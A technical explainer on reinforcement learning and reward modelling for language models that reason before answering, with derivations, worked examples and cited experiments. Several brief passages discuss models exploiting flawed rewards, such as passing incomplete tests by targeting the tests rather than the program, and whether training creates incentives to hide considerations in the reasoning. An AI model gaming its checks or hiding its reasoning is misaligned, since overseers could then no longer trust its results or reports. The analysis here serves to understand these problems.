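# Reward modelling and reinforcement learning for language models that reason before answering

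## Reward-based fine-tuning, with and without reasoning first

Reward-based fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader (a program or another model) scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method to make chat assistants follow instructions and to improve models at mathematics and programming. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying examples.

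Since 2024, developers have increasingly applied reward-based fine-tuning to models that write out reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is often far longer than the answer. In many training set-ups the grader receives only the answer, but the update also changes how the model writes its reasoning, so much of the text that training shapes is never graded directly. This affects how good the answers become, how easily the model can exploit a flawed score, and whether anyone can trust the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

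### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in $y$. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, which changes how likely it is to write each response.

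For open-ended requests there is no answer key, so developers collect comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, then learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that accounts for those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

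$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Only the difference between scores affects these probabilities, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

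*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports how well reward models predict people's preferences. About 40 contractors labelled the data, ranking four to nine responses per prompt for the reward model. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers they had never seen 69.6% of the time. Two labellers from the training group agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model was nearly as good at predicting one person's choice as another person was. That accuracy is respectable, but it still leaves plenty of room for a response to score well without being better.

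A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Persuasive wording cannot raise this reward, but incorrect code can still pass if the tests are incomplete. Verifiable rewards are available only for tasks whose results a program can check.

Both kinds of reward can be *response-only*, meaning the grader computes them from the prompt and final response, without access to the reasoning.

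Most recipes add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. In InstructGPT the quantity to maximise was, leaving out an optional extra term,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to write some response, the penalty for that response is about $2.3\beta$. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the log ratio averaged over the policy's own outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty, which are that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data and that, without some restraint, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

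The penalty coefficient $\beta$ varies a lot. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 in the main run of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only recent drift. Some recipes for mathematics omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration. Omitting it is easier to defend with an answer key than with a reward model, because the key does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, but the policy's outputs may still lose variety.

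### One training step

In each training step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the grader scores them. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the response did than some baseline. It then updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 512 responses (16 for each of 32 questions).

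*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes its baseline from a second learned function, the value function, which estimates from a partial attempt how much reward is still to come. The advantage can therefore differ from one token to the next. PPO also reuses each batch for several small updates, and it clips the objective to do this safely. Once an update has pushed the probability of a sampled token more than, say, 20% away from its value at sampling time, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

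*DeepSeekMath* introduces group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function and uses the mean reward of a group of outputs as the baseline. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage.

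Take five outputs, one of them correct, with reward 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.2. The correct output sits 0.8 above it and each wrong one 0.2 below. The standard deviation is 0.447, so the correct output gets an advantage of +1.79 and each wrong one −0.45. With four correct the picture flips: each correct output gets +0.45 and the lone failure gets −1.79. A rare success on a hard prompt thus pushes the policy about four times as hard as a routine success on an easy one. These are the values that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, list for their own groups of five. They scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which makes no difference, because shifting or stretching all the rewards drops out of the calculation. (The standard deviation here divides by four, one less than the group size. Dividing by five, as some implementations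 do, gives +2.0 and −0.5, and rescales every mixed group of five by the same factor.)

Often all five outputs are right or all five are wrong, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. The figure would be different for a stronger or weaker model than the one that produced those rates. DAPO discards such groups, and Dr. GRPO, the other variant in the title, omits the division by the standard deviation.

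Scores from a reward model almost never tie, so preference training rarely produces groups with no training signal. But dividing by each group's standard deviation gives a group of nearly equal scores the same spread as a group with large differences, which amplifies small errors in the reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. It takes pairs of responses, a preferred $y_w$ and a rejected $y_l$, and minimises

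$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the log ratio of the policy to the reference in place of the reward. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some researchers add sampling back by generating the candidates for each pair with the current policy.

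### The direct policy and the reasoning policy

A *direct policy* samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from $\pi(y \mid x)$. A *reasoning policy* first samples reasoning $z$ from $\pi(z \mid x)$ and then a response from $\pi(y \mid x, z)$. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) uses this notation to describe training for both kinds of policy. In both cases the reward is $r(x,y)$, so the grader does not score the reasoning.

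Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the reward is 1 for a final response of 408.

| | Direct policy | Reasoning policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy generates | "408" | "17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 78, no, 68. The total is 408." and then "408" |
| Software cuts off | nothing | the working, up to the marker that ends it |
| The grader receives | the prompt and "408" | the prompt and "408" |
| The update changes the odds of | "408" | every token of the working, and "408" |

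The grader receives the same input in both columns, but in the right-hand one the reward of 1 also applies to a false statement, that 17 × 4 is 78. If this is the only correct output in a group of five, and the other four begin with the same words, miss the error and end with the answer 418, then each token of the correct output gets +1.79, including those in the error. The error's tokens also get −0.45 in each of the four failures, so the pushes on them cancel over the group (exactly, if the algorithm weights all tokens alike), and the remaining update favours the correction. Real samples do not share their openings so neatly, so separating useful steps from useless ones, known as *credit assignment*, then depends on averaging over many prompts.

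A "direct" policy can still work through a problem by writing intermediate steps in the response itself, as chat models often do with arithmetic. Those steps are then part of $y$, so both the user and the grader see them, and they may raise or lower a reward model's score. The two settings differ in whether there is a separate block of reasoning that the grader does not receive. A reward that ignores the content of that block may still depend on its format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, received part of its reward for putting the markers around its reasoning in the right places.

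### From preference training to hybrid models

InstructGPT answered without reasoning first. OpenAI trained it with PPO against a reward model, and labellers preferred the largest version's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. This kind of preference training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. DPO, introduced in 2023, is an alternative that needs less compute.

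Reasoning models became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. On the 2024 exams of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users and did not say in the announcement what the reward was. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time how little explicit information was available about the training.

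Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* described a training recipe that others could copy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model, with no human demonstrations of reasoning, and was trained using GRPO with rewards for correct final answers and proper format. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew longer during training although it was not rewarded for length. This approach became commonly known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Bhaskar and colleagues then combined the two traditions by training models to reason before answering ordinary chat prompts and using a reward model to grade the responses.

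Later *hybrid models*, such as Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, let users switch a single model between a reasoning mode and a direct mode. To get a direct answer from Qwen3, the software places an empty reasoning block after the prompt, and the model continues from there. Both modes use the same parameters, so training in one can change the other. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in its direct mode only, its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" increased from 1.3 per response to 13. A hybrid model in direct mode is therefore a doubtful substitute for a model that never learned to reason at length.

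This history makes the effect of reasoning hard to isolate. InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1-Zero differ in whether the policy reasons first, but also in their rewards, tasks and base models, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of reasoning itself. Theory can separate these factors by deriving what an update must do to the reasoning under stated assumptions, but it can't determine how large the effect is in a real model. Controlled experiments can measure that. The cleanest ones train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts and reward, and let only one of them reason, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Developers' reports on their own training runs cover far larger models and the rewards that companies use in practice, but they seldom include a matched run without reasoning, and the developer decides which findings to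 publish.

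## Theory: how a reward on the final response reaches the reasoning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise its average reward. For a direct policy, the average for a prompt $x$ runs over responses $y$. For a reasoning policy, it runs over pairs of reasoning $z$ and response $y$. Bhaskar and colleagues write the two objectives as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y).$$

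Both use the same reward function, which does not include $z$. Training still changes the reasoning because the average reward depends on the probability of the reasoning.

### The gradient

Written as a sum, the objective for the reasoning policy is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{z,y}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,r(x,y).$$

Only the two probabilities depend on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so differentiating gives

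$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Moving the parameters along the vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ makes the reasoning $z$ more likely, and moving them along the second vector does the same for the response. A training step samples pairs of reasoning and response, multiplies the bracketed term for each pair by its reward, and averages the results.

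Algorithms subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, which turns it into an advantage $A=r(x,y)-b$. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, the subtraction changes nothing on average. (Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero.) The gradient becomes

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

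The same number $A$ multiplies both terms. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $A$ also multiplies the contribution of every reasoning token. A direct policy has only the term $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so the grader receives all the text whose probability changes.

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) also observes that GRPO gives equal credit to every correct answer in a group, however inefficient or irrelevant its reasoning. PPO can give different tokens different advantages through its value function, but that function learns from the same rewards on final responses, so it has no independent information about the reasoning.

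The gradient has a useful rearrangement. Let $R(x,z)$ be the average reward of the responses that the policy would write after reasoning $z$. Averaging over those responses turns the reasoning term into

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(R(x,z)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big].$$

On average, then, each piece of reasoning gets credit for the quality of the responses it leads to. This is the right way to assign credit for raising the reward, but it means that a valid argument and a meaningless one with the same $R$ get the same credit.

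### The noise that reasoning adds

A real training step uses a limited number of samples, so the spread around the average matters too. Imagine an ideal procedure that, for each sampled response, averaged the update over all the reasoning that could have produced it. Its update for one response would be $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$ is the total probability of the response. With a fixed baseline, the law of total variance gives

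$$\mathrm{Var}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[A^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\mid x,y)\big].$$

The last term is the noise added by using one sampled chain of reasoning instead of all of them. It is zero for a direct policy. For a reasoning policy, it is large when many different chains lead to the same response, and it can be larger when the chains are long. However, the formula compares a reasoning policy with an idealised version of itself, not with a separately trained direct policy. A policy that answers almost every question correctly after reasoning could have less total noise than a direct policy that is right half the time, because its rewards vary less.

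Larger groups reduce the noise from both sources. Some methods instead reduce the noise in the response by rewarding reasoning according to the probability the model then assigns to a reference answer.

### A worked example with two kinds of reasoning

Suppose the policy has two ways of reasoning about a problem. Careful reasoning has probability 0.2 and leads to the right answer 90% of the time. Quick reasoning has probability 0.8 and leads to the right answer 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=0.42$. With that average as the baseline, there are four kinds of sample:

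| Reasoning | Answer | Share of samples | Advantage | Effect on the odds of careful reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | right | 0.18 | +0.58 | up |
| careful | wrong | 0.02 | −0.42 | down |
| quick | right | 0.24 | +0.58 | down |
| quick | wrong | 0.56 | −0.42 | up |

Training discourages quick reasoning even though it accounts for 0.24 of the 0.42 rewarded samples, or 57%, because it also accounts for nearly all the failures. Its expected advantage is $0.3\times0.58-0.7\times0.42=-0.12$, while that of careful reasoning is $0.9\times0.58-0.1\times0.42=+0.48$. The direction of training depends on how often each kind of reasoning succeeds, not on its share of the successes.

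The update favours careful reasoning on average, but in 26% of samples (the quick successes and the careful failures) it moves the odds the wrong way. If one parameter, the log-odds of careful reasoning, controls the choice, the average push on it is 0.096 per sample and the standard deviation is 0.197. It takes about 17 samples before the average is two standard errors above zero. So few are enough because the gap is large: careful reasoning is right 90% of the time and quick reasoning 30%. If careful reasoning were right only 32% of the time, the same confidence would take about 13,500 samples. A group of 8 or 16 outputs therefore gives almost no information about small differences in the quality of reasoning, and training can pick up those differences only across many prompts.

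Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this result for GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the reasoning is correct, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the chances of a right answer after correct and incorrect reasoning. If $q_1>q_0$ and the groups are large, the expected advantages are

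$$\frac{(1-p)(q_1-q_0)}{s}\ \text{ for correct reasoning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-p\,(q_1-q_0)}{s}\ \text{ for incorrect reasoning,}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With careful reasoning in the role of correct reasoning, the numerators are the +0.48 and −0.12 found above. Dividing by $s=0.49$ gives +0.97 and −0.24.

The theorem also holds for small groups. The advantages in any group sum to zero, and a sample's reasoning affects its own advantage only through its reward. So reasoning with an above-average success rate has a positive expected advantage in any group of two or more samples. In groups of five, the example gives expected advantages of +0.74 and −0.19.

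The assumption that $q_1>q_0$ matters much more. Wen and colleagues call it logical coherence and acknowledge that it can fail. A model may have picked up a bias in its initial training that leads to faulty reasoning but happens to produce right answers, and reinforcement learning then strengthens that bias. The same would happen with an incomplete set of software tests if reasoning about how to satisfy the tests passed them more often than reasoning about the program.

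The proof works for any division of reasoning into two kinds, not only correct and incorrect, and Wen and colleagues also apply it to long and short reasoning. If long reasoning succeeds more often, its expected advantage is positive, which would explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew longer during training without any reward for length. Wen and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could cause overthinking, in which a model reasons at length about simple problems.

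*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related cause of overthinking. Anything the model writes after the right answer has appeared in its reasoning still receives the advantage of the whole output. In the paper's matched comparisons, successful outputs contained more checking after the answer had appeared. Needless checking can therefore receive the same credit as the steps that found the answer.

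How well does the sorting work in practice? Wen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with the published DAPO recipe, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge whether the reasoning behind each right answer was correct. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onwards, as their theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. (The judge was itself a language model, so these shares are approximate, although the researchers ran it several times on each output and checked some hard cases by hand.)

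When every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer therefore stays as likely as it was.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) shows the same problem more starkly in a logic experiment. The experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer in the proper format and 0.1 for a wrong one in the proper format. Accuracy on the hard part of ProverQA, a set of logic problems, rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the soundness of the reasoning remained low. Together, the two experiments suggest that a response-only reward favours sound reasoning only to the extent that unsound reasoning makes right answers less likely.

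### The optimum under a KL penalty

The gradient gives the direction of each step. With a KL penalty on the whole output, it is also possible to derive where training would end if it could reach the best possible policy. The objective for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)}\right].$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

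$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum and define

$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses this formula for outputs that contain a chain of reasoning and a solution, and estimates the best attainable value, $\beta\log Z(x)$, by sampling from the reference model.

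Because the reward depends only on $y$, the factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is the same for all reasoning that ends in the same response. Summing over $z$ gives the optimal distribution over responses:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing the joint distribution by this one cancels both $Z(x)$ and the reward:

$$\pi^*(z\mid x,y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y).$$

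Training to this optimum would change how often the model gives each response, but not how often particular reasoning accompanies a given response. If the reference model's reasoning for some answer usually includes a statement that the answer is a guess, the optimal policy's reasoning for that answer includes such a statement equally often. In this idealised setting, a response-only reward creates no incentive to hide considerations or to report them.

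Splitting the penalty shows why. The KL divergence of the whole output is the sum of a response part and a reasoning part:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)\big).$$

The optimal policy leaves the reasoning part at zero because only moving the response part away from zero can earn reward.

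Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use the formula for responses in a method that trains reasoning policies to imitate expert answers. Their proof applies the penalty only to the answers. This gives the same distribution over answers but leaves the reasoning undetermined, because any reasoning is optimal if the answers follow that distribution. Applying the penalty to the whole output ties the reasoning to the reference.

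A penalty on answers alone is also hard to compute, because it requires the total probability of a response over all possible reasoning. Penalizing only the response tokens given the sampled reasoning, $\log\pi(y\mid x,z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)$, is much easier but has a different optimum. With $\beta=1$ in the example above, it would move every output to careful reasoning and raise accuracy to 96%. Some experiments directly vary where the penalty applies.

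With the penalty on the whole output and a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the odds in the example rise from $0.42/0.58=0.72$ to 1.97, which is an accuracy of 0.66. A direct policy that starts at an accuracy of 0.42 also ends at 0.66. One that starts at 0.10, perhaps because the problem is hard to solve without intermediate steps, ends at 0.23. At this optimum, reasoning helps only by making the reference model more accurate.

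### Why real training ends up elsewhere

The optimum assumes that training can set the probability of every output separately, and the example shows how strong this assumption is. At the optimum, careful reasoning rises only from 20% to 30% of outputs. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from quick reasoning, whose success rate rises from 30% to 54%. To achieve this, the model would have to give the correct answer more often after the same hasty working. It could do so by memorising the answer to a problem it sees repeatedly in training, but on a new problem it would have to know an answer that its reasoning hadn't found.

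Consider the opposite extreme, in which training can change how often the model reasons carefully but not how often each kind of reasoning succeeds. The optimal probability of each kind of reasoning is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\,e^{R(x,z)/\beta}$, and the results are quite different:

| What training can change | Accuracy, β = 1 | Careful reasoning, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Careful reasoning, β = 0.1 |
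|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability separately | 66% | 30% | 99.99% | 43% |
| Only the choice of reasoning | 49% | 31% | 89% | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the unrestricted optimum is nearly always right but still reasons quickly in most outputs. The restricted optimum reasons carefully in 99% of outputs, but its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts, so it should fall somewhere between the two. The more it must handle problems it has not memorised, the closer it should be to the restricted optimum (second row), where training does change the mix of reasoning behind a given answer.

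Training also departs from the unrestricted formula because the policy learns only from answers it samples. Under the formula, any right answer with a nonzero starting probability becomes nearly certain once $\beta$ is small enough. The main run of DeepSeek-R1 used $\beta=0.001$, which by this formula would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$. But if a problem is so hard that the policy never samples a right answer, no answer earns a reward and training on that problem has no effect. Training also stops after a finite number of steps, and PPO-style clipping limits how far each batch can move the policy.

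The algorithms also change the objective. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each group, so the penalty's effective strength varies by prompt. Its original form also divides each output's contribution by the output's length, so each token in a long output has less effect on the update. Cai and colleagues removed both divisions because they found that these biased training in their setting, and they excluded outputs above a length limit from the update. DeepSeek-AI renewed the reference during training, which also lets the policy end up further from where it started.

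Without a KL penalty, there is no unique optimum, because every policy that always earns the top reward is equally good, whatever its reasoning looks like. The policy that training reaches depends on the starting model, the order of the prompts and chance.

### Preference pairs that include the reasoning

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the probability of each response in a pair. For a reasoning policy, this probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$, is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, which nobody can compute for a large model. Developers therefore use pairs of whole outputs and put the joint probabilities of reasoning and response, $\pi(z,y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)$, into the same loss.

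Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, treat this as a noisy stand-in for the loss on total probabilities. The optimum derived above supports a somewhat kinder view. At $\pi^*$, the log ratio of a whole output to the reference is $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$ for every $z$, which is also the log ratio of the response on its own. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend only on the responses, both losses have the same ideal solution. Before training reaches it, the two log ratios differ by

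$$\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)},$$

which varies with the particular reasoning in the sample. That difference is where the extra noise comes from.

Each DPO update raises the probability of every token in the preferred output, including its reasoning, and lowers that of every token in the rejected output. In the example with two kinds of reasoning, if each pair has one right and one wrong answer, then in about 41% of pairs the right answer comes from careful reasoning and the wrong one from quick reasoning. Only 2% have the reverse. In the remaining 57%, both answers come from the same kind of reasoning, so the balance between the two kinds stays roughly the same. DPO on whole outputs therefore favours the kind of reasoning that more often leads to right answers, as the policy gradient does.

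Zhu, Chen and colleagues measured one sign of the noise. They sampled five outputs per question from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning on and off, and compared how much the log-probability of the output varied within each set of five. The variance with reasoning on was 10.17 times as high for a 7-billion-parameter model, 3.68 times for a 1.5-billion one, and only 1.23 times for a newer 8-billion one. Outputs with reasoning were also two to three times as long. The variance of log-probabilities is only indirect evidence of noise in the gradients, and the problem may be modest, given the small increase for the newest model.

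Their remedy averages the usual gradient with one computed from pairs in which the reasoning block is empty. Weighting the two equally cuts the variance from sampling reasoning to a quarter of its original value. Averaging with any fixed vector would do the same, so the benefit depends on whether the second gradient points in a useful direction. It apparently did in their tests, where the 7-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode had a win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, compared with 18.3% for ordinary DPO. But the mixture also trains the model on additional pairs, so lower variance may not fully explain the improvement.

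### When reinforcement learning selects thinking

The derivations so far assume that the policy writes reasoning. They do not explain why training should favour writing any reasoning when the reasoning itself earns no reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies this question in a more abstract setting.

They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in a state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps ahead is worth $\gamma^t$ times its face value. A *thought MDP* adds a set of thought states, a set of thought actions and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step the agent is in an environment state $s$ and a thought state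 $\tau$, and it chooses one action of either type:

- An environment action changes $s$, leaves $\tau$ alone and may earn a reward.
- A thought action changes $\tau$, leaves $s$ alone and earns nothing.

In a language model, the environment state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the thought state is the reasoning so far. Reasoning tokens are thought actions and response tokens are environment actions. Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action has a fixed result, that a positive reward is reachable from every state, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption rules out thinking merely to put off a penalty.

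Their first result is that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose it took $k$ of them in state $s$ before acting from thought state $\tilde\tau$. Its value (expected discounted reward) would be $\gamma^k$ times the value of starting from $\tilde\tau$. A policy that skipped the thoughts and behaved from the start as this one does from $\tilde\tau$ would earn the same rewards $k$ steps sooner, so the original policy was not optimal.

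Two premises of this apparent proof that reasoning models should not exist do not fit language models well. One is that $\gamma<1$. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, however far the token is from the end, which amounts to setting $\gamma=1$. An optimal policy may then do any amount of thinking, because thinking does not reduce the return unless there is a length limit or a penalty on tokens.

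The other doubtful premise is that the policy can copy its later behaviour. An agent with a separate entry for every combination of states can do that, but a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it may be unable to write the answer to a hard problem without the intermediate steps. Hanna and Corrado leave agents of limited capacity to future work.

Their second result concerns training instead of its end point. *Policy iteration* alternates between computing the value $v_\pi$ of the current policy and switching, in every state, to the action with the best value. Suppose the policy currently takes an environment action in $(s,\tau)$, and the improvement step replaces it with a thought action that leads to $\tau'$. The thought action is worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$, and it must beat every environment action, including the current one. Therefore

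$$v_\pi(s,\tau)<\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')<v_\pi(s,\tau').$$

Training selects thinking only if the policy already does better from the new thought state than from the old one, so the starting policy must contain useful behaviour for a thought to trigger. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an environment action might be better than thinking.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much reasoning must improve accuracy to be worthwhile. For example, if a model is right 42% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time after 200 tokens of reasoning, and every token is discounted, reasoning first is worthwhile only if $\gamma^{200}\times0.9>0.42$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.996.

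Hanna and Corrado illustrate the two results using a line of ten states with a reward at the right-hand end, two thought states and $\gamma=0.9$. The initial policy always moves left, away from the reward, in the first thought state and always moves right in the second. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first thought state switches to the second and then walks to the reward. Switching reduces the value by 10%, but moving right without switching would be worse, because the agent would turn back at the next step. After four rounds, the agent moves right directly when it is near the reward and still switches first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it moves right everywhere and no longer thinks.

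In this example, thinking is an aid that disappears once training has improved the direct behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs, by contrast, kept growing over training, plausibly because its training used no discount and the network has limited capacity.

When a policy learns from samples, thinking can also help it find rewards. Hanna and Corrado let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be lower bounds on the chance of reaching a goal from the initial thought state and from a second thought state. If the policy takes the thought action that leads from the first state to the second with probability at least $p_c$, and $p_c\,p_1>p_0$, then thinking lowers an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn. For instance, if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts without reasoning and half the time with it, reasoning in 1% of attempts makes successes about six times as common.

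To test whether language models meet the condition for thinking, Hanna and Corrado gave 11 open models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt contained only the sum, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. The other also included the partial results 8599, 13536 and 20018, so the model only had to add 20018 and 6850. Every model was more accurate with the partial results. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 0.9% to 95.2%, Llama-2-7b from 0% to 48.8%, and Tulu-2-7b, the weakest with partial results, from 0.3% to 28.5%.

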